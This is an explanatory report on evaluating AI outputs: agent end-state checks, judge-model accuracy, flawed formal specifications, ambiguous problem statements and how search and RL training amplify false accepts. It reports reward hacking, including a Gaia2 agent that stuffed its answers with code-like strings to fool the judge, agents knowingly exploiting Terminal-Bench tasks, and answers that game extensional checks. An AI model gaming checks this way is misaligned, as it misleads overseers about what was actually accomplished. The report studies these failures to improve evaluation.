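One output from this work resembles the useless notice. The model had to work out how much a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most, given that it sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each and would sell 25 more for every yuan off. The answer also had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted passages, four keywords, and the word "interview" at least five times. The model printed "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, over and over. The shop should cut the price by 19.6 yuan,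 for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan, so comparing the output with those two numbers would have exposed the failure.

To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rates the answer as a whole. A response that met its constraints got an extra point if the rating was high enough, and otherwise lost half a point. The score on AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell back to 30%, which erased most of the improvement on unseen constraints.

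### Grading agents by the state they leave behind

An evaluator can inspect the files, databases or applications an agent has changed, whichever commands it used. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests agents that work by typing commands. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having an instruction, an isolated computer environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution. The agent doesn't have to follow the reference solution, as long as the tests pass at the end.

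Version 2.0 has 89 such tasks, including compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.1 has the same number but fixes some instructions and environments. According to Artificial Analysis, a harder version 4.0 has 66 tasks.

In tau-bench, an agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a benchmark that compares the final state of the environment with a stored correct state. That stored state is a reference answer in the form of a database. If a customer would accept any morning flight under $300, the stored state contains only one of those flights, and the comparison rejects the rest. A test would accept them all if it instead checked that the booking is in the customer's name and that the flight leaves before noon and costs less than $300.

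Comparing the whole database also catches changes that nobody requested, which checking only those three properties can miss. An evaluator can catch these changes without a reference state by adding a fourth property, that nothing has changed except the new booking and its payment.

### Full and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) applies end-state checks to long office jobs on a desktop computer. It has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). The first OSWorld graded each task pass or fail. On long tasks, this means an agent that does nearly everything but omits a final verification gets the same zero as one that achieves nothing. OSWorld 2.0 therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and tests all of them against the final state. The agent can reach them in any order.

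Each task i receives a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. With N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the two overall scores as

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N.

An agent that completes half the tasks and makes no progress on the others scores 50 for both progress and task completion. If it instead gets halfway through every task, it scores 50 for progress and 0 for completion.

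Real agents fall between these extremes. The table shows the results for two models in *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Binary | Partial | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5 | 48.4 | 37% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 | 41% |

When tasks have many checkpoints, an agent can get a high partial score but a low binary one. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, it would complete only 25% of the tasks. This example is simplified, because actual checkpoints aren't independent and one early mistake can spoil several.

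Whether to use a partial or a binary score depends on what the score is for. A partial score lets developers see small improvements long before an agent completes any task. A binary score is closer to what matters to someone who wants to leave a job to an agent, because if the agent half-finishes a payroll, a person still has to find out which half is missing. A half-finished payroll may also be worse than an untouched one, but the agent would still get partial credit for it.

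Scores from different papers also need to be compared with care. *RSIAgent* covers only the 82 tasks that work offline and scores one of them as zero because its setup failed. *LongHorizon-Harness* covers all 108 tasks but uses an earlier release and lets the agent type commands as well as click.

### What the end state leaves out

A check of the final state can miss damage outside the part it inspects. Suppose an agent has to install a program on a full disk and makes room by deleting the user's photographs. If the tests only run the program, the agent passes. The evaluator can list all files before and after the task and reject any change the task doesn't need. Comparing the lists doesn't catch effects that leave the environment, such as a message to a customer, so the environment has to log them.

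The final state may not show an agent's unauthorized steps either. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a paper by researchers at Scale AI, examines how agents passed Terminal-Bench 2.1. On 78 tasks that all the compared OpenAI models passed, it reports deliberate exploitation by GPT-5.5 on one task and by GPT-5.6 Sol on ten. The rates for four Claude models were between 1.5% and 4.5%. A pass counted as exploitation only if the record showed how the agent bypassed the task, that it did so knowingly, and that the bypass was relevant to the grade. Some benchmarks account for such violations in the score. For example, Artificial Analysis describes AutomationBench-AA as measuring the share of a task's objectives completed without breaking a guardrail.

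An agent can also pass by guessing. One question in Gaia2 is "Which city do most of my friends live in?" To work out the answer, an agent has to compare the user's contacts with their conversations. An agent that opens neither and names the largest city in the country may still be right. The evaluator can repeat the task with different contacts that change the right answer. An agent whose guesses each have a 30% chance of being right has less than a 3% chance of passing three such versions.

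### Checking the actions that change something

Froger and colleagues at Meta built Gaia2 to check agents more closely than an end-state check does, without prescribing every step. Gaia2 simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, messages, a calendar and a taxi service. It separates *read* actions, such as searching the inbox, from *write* actions, such as sending an email, and agents may read as much as they like. For each of the 800 basic scenarios, people listed the smallest set of write actions that solves the task, and the verifier compares the agent's write actions with this list.

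1. It counts how often the agent used each write tool. The counts must be the same as in the list.
2. It looks for an action by the agent to match each action in the list. Some details must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. For the text of a message, a judge model decides whether the two versions are equivalent.
3. It checks the order where one action depends on another. Independent actions can come in any order.
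4. If the task sets a time, the action must fall between 5 seconds before it and 25 seconds after.

The agent passes only if every action in the list has a match. The list leaves out everything the agent does to gather information, which a reference procedure would include.

The verifier can distinguish an agent that enters an appointment correctly from one that puts it in the wrong place and then corrects it. Both leave the same calendar, but the second agent fails because it used extra write actions. Froger and colleagues value this distinction for safety. Whether the agent deserves to fail depends on the consequences of its mistake. If the first entry sent invitations to ten people, they had the wrong appointment for a while, but if nobody else saw it, the user has little reason to object.

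The method also assumes that the task permits only the listed set of write actions. If the list specifies the Chats app, an agent that sends the message through the Messages app fails, even if the recipient reads both. Gaia2 relies on precise task statements to prevent such false rejections.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 agent runs that they had labelled by hand. They compared the verifier with a simpler method, in which the same judge model received all the agent's actions and all the criteria at once and gave a single verdict.

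| Method | Agreement with the labels | Precision: accepted runs that were right | Recall: right runs that it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Judge model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

These figures imply that about 31% of the runs were right and that the judge alone accepted about a third of the wrong ones. The verifier accepted fewer than 1% of them. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, so the difference comes from restricting the judge to small questions and leaving the rest to code. However, the labels recorded the verdict the verifier was supposed to give, so rejecting a run that solved the task in a way the rules exclude, such as through the other messaging app, would presumably not count as an error.

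### How an agent in training overwhelmed the judge

Froger and colleagues also used an early version of the verifier to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent found a weakness in how the verifier checked scenarios that only require searching for information. A correct run in these scenarios contains only one write action, the message with the answer, so the verdict depended almost entirely on how the judge model assessed that message.

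The agent learned to fill this message with strings that looked like program code, which became more complex as training went on. In one case, it had to find the contact the user had the most appointments with. Its message introduced the most common contact, then continued with a long series of nested "if" and "end if" commands, like those web templates use to fill in a name. The judge model accepted the message even though it never named anyone.

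The designers repaired the check by giving the judge another question, identical for every task, about the style of the message. In their later experiments this stopped the exploit, and they saw no further reward hacking. That result covers only the strategies the agent tried in those runs, and the new question still relies on a judge model.

Code could have made part of the decision. Gaia2's annotators had instructions to choose search questions with short, easily verified answers, so a program could check that the message contained the right name and none of the user's other contacts. This check would reject both the tangle of code and a message that listed every contact, though it might also reject a correct answer that mentioned the runner-up.

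### When a judge has to decide

Code can't adequately test requirements that depend on meaning. OSWorld 2.0's examples are whether an edited image looks as requested and whether an email suits its context. To check these, an evaluator needs a person or a judge model, usually working from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the output must meet. For the landlord's notice, the criteria could be that a tenant would learn the day, the hours and the reason, and that the notice adds nothing untrue. The second notice fails on the hours and the reason.

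OSWorld 2.0 requires its judges to answer yes-or-no questions like these instead of giving a general grade. Its developers test each question on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones, and use it only if the supported judge models are consistently accurate.

Newer tests of instruction following have also moved towards rubrics. *LIFT* (2026) describes two tests with criteria written by experts. AdvancedIF has an average of 6 to 10 criteria per prompt, and ComplexConstraints has 10 to 40. A longer rubric covers more of what the user needs, but an output can still meet every criterion and contain a serious error that none of them covers. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a benchmark for legal work, therefore also compares each document with its sources and gives no credit if the document contains a material fabrication.

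Code and judge models can be used together. In *VerIF* (2025), code checked the constraints it could decide, a judge model checked the others, and their combined results supplied the reward for training a model. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72.0% on CFBench, another test of instruction following. Without the judge, these scores fell to 74.7% and 59.0%. Two variants without the code scored 81.7% and 76.2% on IFEval, and 70.0% and 73.0% on CFBench. The judge therefore improved the score even on IFEval, where code decides every constraint.

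### How often judges are wrong

Judge models make mistakes even when they are given the right answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,989 expert-level questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer and a model's response. Experts labelled 45% of the responses correct. The judges had to decide whether each response agreed with its reference answer, though the two could express the same result differently.

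The best judge reached an accuracy of 96.48% in chemistry. Models trained specifically as judges were the most accurate but tended to reject correct answers written in an unusual form. General-purpose models accepted more of these answers but also more wrong ones. Some models gave no usable verdict when the test limited their reply to eight tokens (short pieces of text), so an evaluator should count missing verdicts separately from rejections.

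These accuracies don't apply to judging soft properties, because that task has no reference answer. The Scale AI researchers warn that judges without a reference tend to give too much credit. Their own judges decided whether an agent had earned its pass. A second judge challenged every verdict of the first, and a different kind of model settled disagreements, which changed 7.9% of the cases.

To test this arrangement, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or deliberate exploitation. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same label on all 31. Zero errors in 31 runs is still compatible with an error rate of about 9%, and these were the runs clear enough for two people to agree on. The judges could not be checked on the other eight because those runs had no agreed label.

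The effect of a judge's error depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts. In OSWorld 2.0, judge models account for 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of the score for a task, so an occasional mistake changes the partial score very little. But in the binary score, one false rejection at a checkpoint marks a completed task as incomplete. In *LongHorizon-Harness*, the same model, qwen3.7-plus, operated the computer, played the user and acted as the evaluator's judge. If it misunderstood what makes an email appropriate, it could write a bad one as the agent and approve it as the judge.

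## How a wrong output can satisfy every stated property

A proof checker hardly ever errs about whether a program meets its specification, but it can still accept a wrong program if the specification doesn't match what the user needs. A judge model can also make mistakes in the check itself, such as misreading an email.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, three languages whose tools can check a proof that a program meets its specification. They had nine language models write the programs and proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks tested in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. One of the Lean successes, on problem LC0033, is a program that does nothing useful.

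### The empty list, proved correct

The program for LC0033 should return the distinct values in a list of integers, in ascending order. For [5, 3, 5, 2], the right output is [2, 3, 5]. The specification calls the input `l` and the output `result`, and states two conditions. The brackets added here to the first condition show how Lean parses it.

- `∀ x, (x ∈ result ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1))`
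- `List.Sorted Int.le result`

The first condition means that an integer is in the output if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. The second means that the output is in ascending order.

A model submitted a program that returns the empty list for every input, along with a proof of a few lines, and Lean accepted the proof.

1. Take any integer x. The statement "x is in the output" is false, because the empty list has no members.
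2. The statement "x occurs exactly once in the output" is also false, because x occurs zero times.
3. The right side of the first condition requires x to be in the input and to occur exactly once in the output. Its second half is false, so the whole right side is false, even if x is in the input.
4. An "if and only if" statement is true when both sides are true or both are false. Here both are false for every x, so the first condition holds.
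5. The second condition holds too, because an empty list always counts as sorted.

The intended property was probably that the output has the same members as the input and that each occurs once. But the count is on the right side of the "if and only if", so it helps decide which numbers the output must contain. If the output leaves out 5, the count for 5 is zero, the right side is false, and the property no longer requires the output to contain 5.

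The same reasoning shows that the specification accepts exactly the sorted, duplicate-free selections from the input. If x is in the output, the first condition requires it to be in the input and to occur only once in the output. If x is not in the output, its count there is zero, so both sides of the condition are false and the condition holds whether or not x is in the input. For [5, 3, 5, 2], the specification accepts eight outputs, of which only the last is right: [], [2], [3], [5], [2, 3], [2, 5], [3, 5] and [2, 3, 5].

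An input with m different values has 2^m such selections. The task file contains an example with six different values, so the specification accepts 64 outputs for it, 63 of them wrong. The example is in a comment, which Lean ignores, but running the program on it would have exposed the fault.

### A corrected specification

It is tempting to repair the first condition by moving a bracket:

`∀ x, ((x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧ result.count x = 1)`

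The specification now requires every integer to occur exactly once in the output, including integers that are not in the input. No finite list can do that, so no program can satisfy it. This error is easier to notice than the original one, because nobody can prove that a program meets the specification.

A correct version applies the count only to members of the output:

- `∀ x, (x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l)`
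- `∀ x, (x ∈ result → result.count x = 1)`
- `List.Sorted Int.le result`

The table applies the original and corrected specifications to six possible outputs for [5, 3, 5, 2].

| Output | What is wrong with it | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 3, 5] | Nothing | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | All three values are missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 5] | 2 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
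| [2, 3, 3, 5] | 3 occurs twice | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4, 5] | 4 is not in the input | Rejects | Rejects |
| [5, 3, 2] | The order is wrong | Rejects | Rejects |

An author who tested the original with only the right answer and the last three wrong ones would have found no fault in it. The test also has to include an output with something missing.

For this problem, a short argument can replace further testing. If two lists have the same members, contain no repeats and are in ascending order, they must be identical, so the corrected specification accepts at most one output for each input. The right output meets all three conditions, so it is the only one accepted. This also holds for the empty input, where the right output is the empty list.

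### How often proved programs meet the wrong specification

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, roughly 120 programs in total. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. The sample gives small and large sources equal weight, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the whole benchmark.

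One weak specification, for a function that combines two lists by convolution (an operation used in signal processing), fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would pass. In a bad translation from Dafny to Verus, the model used placeholder text for functions the source had left undefined and replaced the definition of a valid input with `true`, so every input counted as valid.

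It would be unfair to call such cases cheating, because Bursuc and colleagues gave the models the formal specification without a description in ordinary language. The model that returned the empty list had no way to know that anyone wanted more. They regard these as valid tasks that differ from the intended ones. But they block attempts to get around the proof checker with commands such as `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof.

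In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same fault in 13,716 files generated for 762 Verus tasks. Each file contains a program, a specification and a proof. In one file, the program must return a shortest list from a given collection. The specification requires the result to have the right length but doesn't require it to come from the collection, so if the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the specification accepts [9].

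A specification can also be so empty that every program meets it, either because it applies only to inputs that can't exist or because it requires only something that is always true. Wang, Jiang and colleagues checked for both faults, tried the specifications on sample inputs and outputs, and used Verus to try to prove each one equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus had accepted passed all three checks.

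The remaining 57.7% are not necessarily all wrong, because failing to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. The sample inputs and outputs give firmer evidence, and they ruled out 23.6% of the accepted files. But the samples can miss faults too. Of the files that passed them, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

Some of the disagreements came from errors in the references. Screening flagged 61 of the 762 references, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. One reference lacked a guarantee, and 11 generated specifications disagreed with it. When the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 became equivalent to the reference, which shows that the model had stated the requirement better than the benchmark in those cases.

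### Can models translate a requirement faithfully?

A specification is *faithful* if it accepts exactly the outputs that the requirement allows. In Verus-SpecGym, Agarwal and colleagues measured faithfulness by giving models 581 programming problems in ordinary language and asking them to write only the specifications. They then tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong outputs. Many of these test cases came from Codeforces contestants who had tried to break each other's programs.

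Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, while three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Many of the open models' specifications contained syntax errors or did not compile, so their scores partly reflect their ability to write valid Verus code.

GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and right outputs. So for nearly a fifth of the problems, it wrote a specification that accepted every correct case in the tests but also at least one incorrect case. This may be partly because the agents had three sample cases to check their specifications against while writing, and a correct specification should accept all three. Checking against these samples could not reveal that a specification was too weak.

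A model can solve a problem and still specify it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified wrongly and that have only one right output for each input. The same model wrote a working Python program for 153 of them. It was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications, judging 49 correct out of 191 that compiled but failed a test.

### Patches that pass every test

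Programming contest problems are stated precisely, but bug reports for real software often aren't. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents could see the developers' fix and the hidden tests when writing these reference specifications.

One task comes from Matplotlib, a Python charting library, which cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the chart's edges from a simplified set of points. The specification requires a rectangle that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. If it only required the rectangle to contain every point, a rectangle a thousand times too large would satisfy it.

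Ma and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt the tasks without a specification, and 85.0% of its patches passed the hidden tests. An AI auditor then searched for inputs that made passing patches behave wrongly. After the audit, only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved.

The paper states that the audit overturned 26.8% of the patches that passed every test, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points, from 85.0% to 58.2% of all 500 tasks. The audit reduced the count from 425 patches to 291, so it overturned 134 of the 425 that had passed, or 31.5%.

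A program checked each finding by rerunning the auditor's counterexample, which counted only if it failed on the model's patch and succeeded on the developers' repair. An inconclusive search counted in favour of the model's patch. A confirmed counterexample is good evidence that the two patches behave differently, but weaker evidence that the model's patch is wrong, because the developers' repair may include behaviour that nobody asked for. The paper also reports close agreement between AI judges, but they were assessing specifications in a separate audit.

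The same audit on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that such habits could matter. It overturned about 72% of the passing patches, lowering the share of tasks solved from 61.2% to 17.4%. The developers' repairs in that benchmark are about ten times as large, which leaves more room for both real errors and harmless differences. People would need to review a sample of the counterexamples before treating these figures as rates of wrong patches.

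The paper is also inconsistent, because its main results include an audit of the unaided patches on SWE-bench Verified that an appendix describes as not yet run. A similar audit in that appendix, of patches written together with a structured list of requirements, found violations in 122 of 421 passing patches (29.0%). The two results are close, but they come from the same method and would share its errors.

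### Specifications that leave out part of the job

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could write its own specification from the fault report and the existing code. A panel of AI auditors accepted between 46.0% and 61.4% of the specifications, depending on the verification system. Few failed because they wrongly excluded valid inputs or let a faulty version of the modelled functions pass. The most common failure, affecting 42.5% on average, was omitting some of the behaviour the report required.

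A repair often changes several functions. If a specification describes one of them perfectly but omits another, a program can satisfy the specification while the omitted function is still wrong. Ma and colleagues repeated the test four times with one verification system. The model wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the tasks and never for 28%. For nearly half, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single success is weak evidence that the model can do a task reliably.

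Asking the agent to write a specification before its patch did not help it solve more tasks. Giving it the reference specification raised its score on the hidden tests from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. About three points of this gain may come from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the score to 88.2%. The agent rarely weakened the specification it received, even though a weaker one would have been easier to prove.

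The benefit did not carry over to SWE-Bench Pro. Agents solved between 55.8% and 59.9% of those tasks with a reference specification, compared with 61.2% without one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification, though correct about the central function, drew the agents' attention to only part of a much larger repair.

### When the requirement has several meanings

Whoever wrote LC0033 knew what the program should do but wrote it down wrongly. In other cases, the original request has more than one meaning, and translating it faithfully requires choosing one. Several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős show how much can depend on that choice.

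Problem 741 on the Erdős Problems website concerns a set A of positive integers. A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. Suppose A + A has positive density, meaning roughly that it contains more than a negligible share of the integers. Can we always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

"Density" has several standard definitions, all based on the share of the integers up to N that belong to the set. If the share approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the natural density. If the share keeps fluctuating, the upper density is the highest value it keeps approaching, and the lower density is the lowest. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 falls to 1/9 just before each power of ten and then climbs to about 5/9, so these numbers have a lower density of 1/9, an upper density of 5/9, and no natural density.

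Mathematicians have settled the question for two definitions of "density", but it remains open for a third. For upper density, the answer is yes. If A itself has positive upper density, assigning its members alternately to the two parts gives each part half of A's upper density. Adding a part's smallest member to all its members then gives a set of sums as dense as that part.

If A has density zero, we can choose cut-off points N₁, N₂, N₃, ..., each much larger than the last, at which A + A contains a substantial share of the integers. The members of A between consecutive cut-offs go alternately into A₁ and A₂. At each cut-off, very few sums involve a number from an earlier stretch, so whichever of A₁ and A₂ received the latest stretch produces nearly all the sums.

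This argument does not work for lower density, because each part goes through long stretches without new members, and the share of its sums falls towards zero. Anyone who says problem 741 is solved therefore has to specify which density they mean.

### An easy reading of problem 124

The ambiguity in problem 124 made a supposedly hard question easy. Choose several whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, d_k as bases, all different and at least 3, such that

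1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(d_k − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is the sum of three numbers, one for each base, whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1.

A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of different powers of d. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of an Erdős problem about such sums, in which the powers include d⁰, or 1. The proof passed Lean's check, but mathematicians objected that including d⁰ made the statement much easier than the problem Erdős had in mind.

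The easy version has a short proof. List the powers of all the bases in ascending order. For 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Let M be the next power in the list. The powers of each base d already listed add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Together, these sums come to at least M − 1, because of the condition on the bases.

Suppose sums of the powers already listed produce every integer from 0 to their total, S. Since S is at least M − 1, adding M to these sums extends the range to S + M without a gap. Repeating this step produces every positive integer, which is more than the question required.

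Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7 and the argument fails because no sum produces 1 or 2. The answer can also change. For example, if all the bases are even, no sum of their higher powers is odd. Aristotle's proof does not address the version that Erdős published with three co-authors in 1996, which excludes the low powers and requires that the bases have no common factor.

### The Navier–Stokes problem with a force

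The official text can also allow something that many experts would leave out. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

In this equation, u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an external force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether smooth flows in three dimensions stay smooth forever. The official problem description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one would qualify for the prize.

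Two of the statements are that, without an external force, every suitable smooth flow remains smooth, either in all of space or in a repeating pattern. The other two are that smoothness can break down when a force is allowed. To prove one of these, it is enough to find one smooth starting flow and one smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the problem with an unreleased model. The claimed solution uses a force, which the problem's text permits, but many experts understand the problem as asking what a fluid does when nothing pushes it. A carefully designed force might cause a breakdown that would never happen in an undisturbed fluid, so proving that some forced flow breaks down would not settle whether every unforced flow stays smooth.

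As of early October 2026, OpenAI's solution is claimed but not accepted. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute can't consider the solution for the prize before September 2028.

### Does solving the problem as written count?

People who think an answer counts if it meets the written terms can point out that a solver and a judge share only the text. If a judge can reject a valid solution by appealing to an unwritten intention, nobody can know in advance what will count. This argument is strong for the Clay problem, because its author included the force deliberately and the institute published the terms in 2000. A correct proof of one of the four statements would meet those terms, even if most experts would have preferred a different question.

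Others reply that people pose problems to understand something, and that the text is only an attempt to describe it. Nobody working on problem 124 wanted to know whether including the number 1 made it trivial. An expert who noticed the easy reading would probably have asked for a correction instead of announcing a solution. On this view, a proof of the wrong statement is useful mainly because it exposes the error in the text.

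Both sides can accept that the proof is correct, but they disagree about which question it answers. Written evidence of the original intention can often help resolve this. LC0033 came with an example that the empty list fails, and problem 124 had another published version. For the Clay problem, the best evidence of what the prize requires is the official text, which allows the force. The institute could reasonably accept a correct forced solution while mathematicians go on treating the unforced problem as open.

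The choice of reading also affects what a solution shows about an AI system. Aristotle's proof shows that the system could find an argument others had overlooked, but counting it as the solution to a hard problem would exaggerate the system's ability. The evaluator should publish the exact problem statement next to the result. If someone later finds that the statement was too easy, the evaluator can keep the result under its original wording and add the harder version as a separate problem.

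## What happens when a system is trained or selected to pass

The empty-list program for LC0033 satisfied a faulty specification on a single task. Developers also use checks on a much larger scale, to choose among thousands of outputs or to train a model by rewarding the outputs that pass. Both are forms of search, which can make false accepts the usual result even if they were rare to begin with.

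### How search multiplies a rare false accept

Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 0.1% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong in a way that the check misses. With one attempt per task, about 1% of tasks end in a false accept. If the model instead makes up to 500 attempts at each task and submits the first one that passes, it will pass the check on 99.6% of tasks, and ten out of every eleven passes will be false accepts. About 90% of tasks now end in a false accept, although the check hasn't changed.

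If each attempt instead has a 50% chance of being right, only about 2% of tasks end in a false accept, even after many attempts. That share depends on how common false accepts are relative to right outputs, so hard tasks are the most vulnerable.

Training can have the same effect. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model attempts many tasks and an automatic check supplies the reward. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each task and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A false accept earns the same reward as a right answer. In a simplified version, training raises the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the failing answers disappear but the ratio of ten false accepts to one right answer stays the same.

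What a model learns on one task affects its answers to others. A trick that passes on every task earns reward on all of them, so it can spread faster than right answers that each take separate work. Gaia2's agent found such a trick when it filled its messages with text that looked like code. Unrelated mistakes, which share no such trick, may become rarer as the model gets better at the tasks.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) explains why it also matters whether a check repeats its errors. If a check errs at random, it may pass a wrong answer once and fail it the next time, so the errors largely average out. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which RLVR tolerated up to 15% of such noise with little loss. A fixed set of tests, however, accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which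 persistent false accepts held training back or made it collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied mathematically when an imperfect reward is safe to optimize. They compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the stand-in that people actually use for training. A policy π specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

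J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from π′ to π then improves one reward and worsens the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

When a check accepts some wrong outputs, we can define the true reward as 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, and the proxy reward as 1 for an output that passes the check and 0 for one that fails. The table compares five policies on a single task.

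| Policy | True reward | Check's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives a right output | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives a false accept | 0 | 1 |
| Always gives an output that fails | 0 | 0 |
| Right 50%, fails 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right 40%, false accept 30%, fails 30% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the first three policies were the only ones possible, the two rewards would be unhackable. The check gives a right output and a false accept the same reward, but it never ranks two of these policies in the opposite order from the true reward. It does reverse the order of the last two policies, because it gives a higher reward to the one that is right less often. A language model samples its outputs, so its policy can mix outputs in this way.

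Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for cases with finitely many situations and actions, where the system can reach every situation. The set of possible policies must also contain some policy together with all those sufficiently close to it. Under these conditions, an unhackable pair of reward functions must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even if the system is limited to policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy.

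*Defining and characterising reward hacking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, outlines an argument about systems whose actions can also depend on earlier events. Such a system can toss a coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow.

1. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value. Then some policy is the best by both rewards, and some policy is the worst by both.
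2. Rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Following the best policy with probability λ, and the worst otherwise, scores λ on both.
3. Take any other policy, and call its true score a and its proxy score b. If a is less than b, choose λ between them. The mixed policy then has a higher true score and a lower proxy score, so the rewards are hackable after all. The same argument works if a is greater than b.
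4. So a equals b for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Useful proxies can exist when the system has only finitely many policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this second theorem with a correction. It describes each policy by how often, on average, the policy takes each action in each situation. If these descriptions don't all lie on one line, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't give them all the same value.

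Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans or always skips each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. If the robot can also choose rooms at random, the two-room proxy is hackable too, because it gives a higher score to cleaning the attic half the time than to cleaning the kitchen every time, while the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

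Under these strict definitions, a proxy is "hackable" if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even if training never makes that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strictness weakens their conclusion, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". An unhackable proxy can also still lead to a bad result. With only the first three policies in the table, for example, a system could go from producing outputs that fail the test to producing false accepts, without ever producing a correct output. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but only experiments can show how often training goes wrong.

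### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran such an experiment with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, and the rule must capture a pattern in the trains' attributes. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a correct rule would be "A train is eastbound if it has a red car."

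The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual check applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting directions with the labels. Helff and colleagues call this *extensional verification*. It also accepts the answer "train 0 is eastbound", which labels both trains correctly but doesn't describe a pattern.

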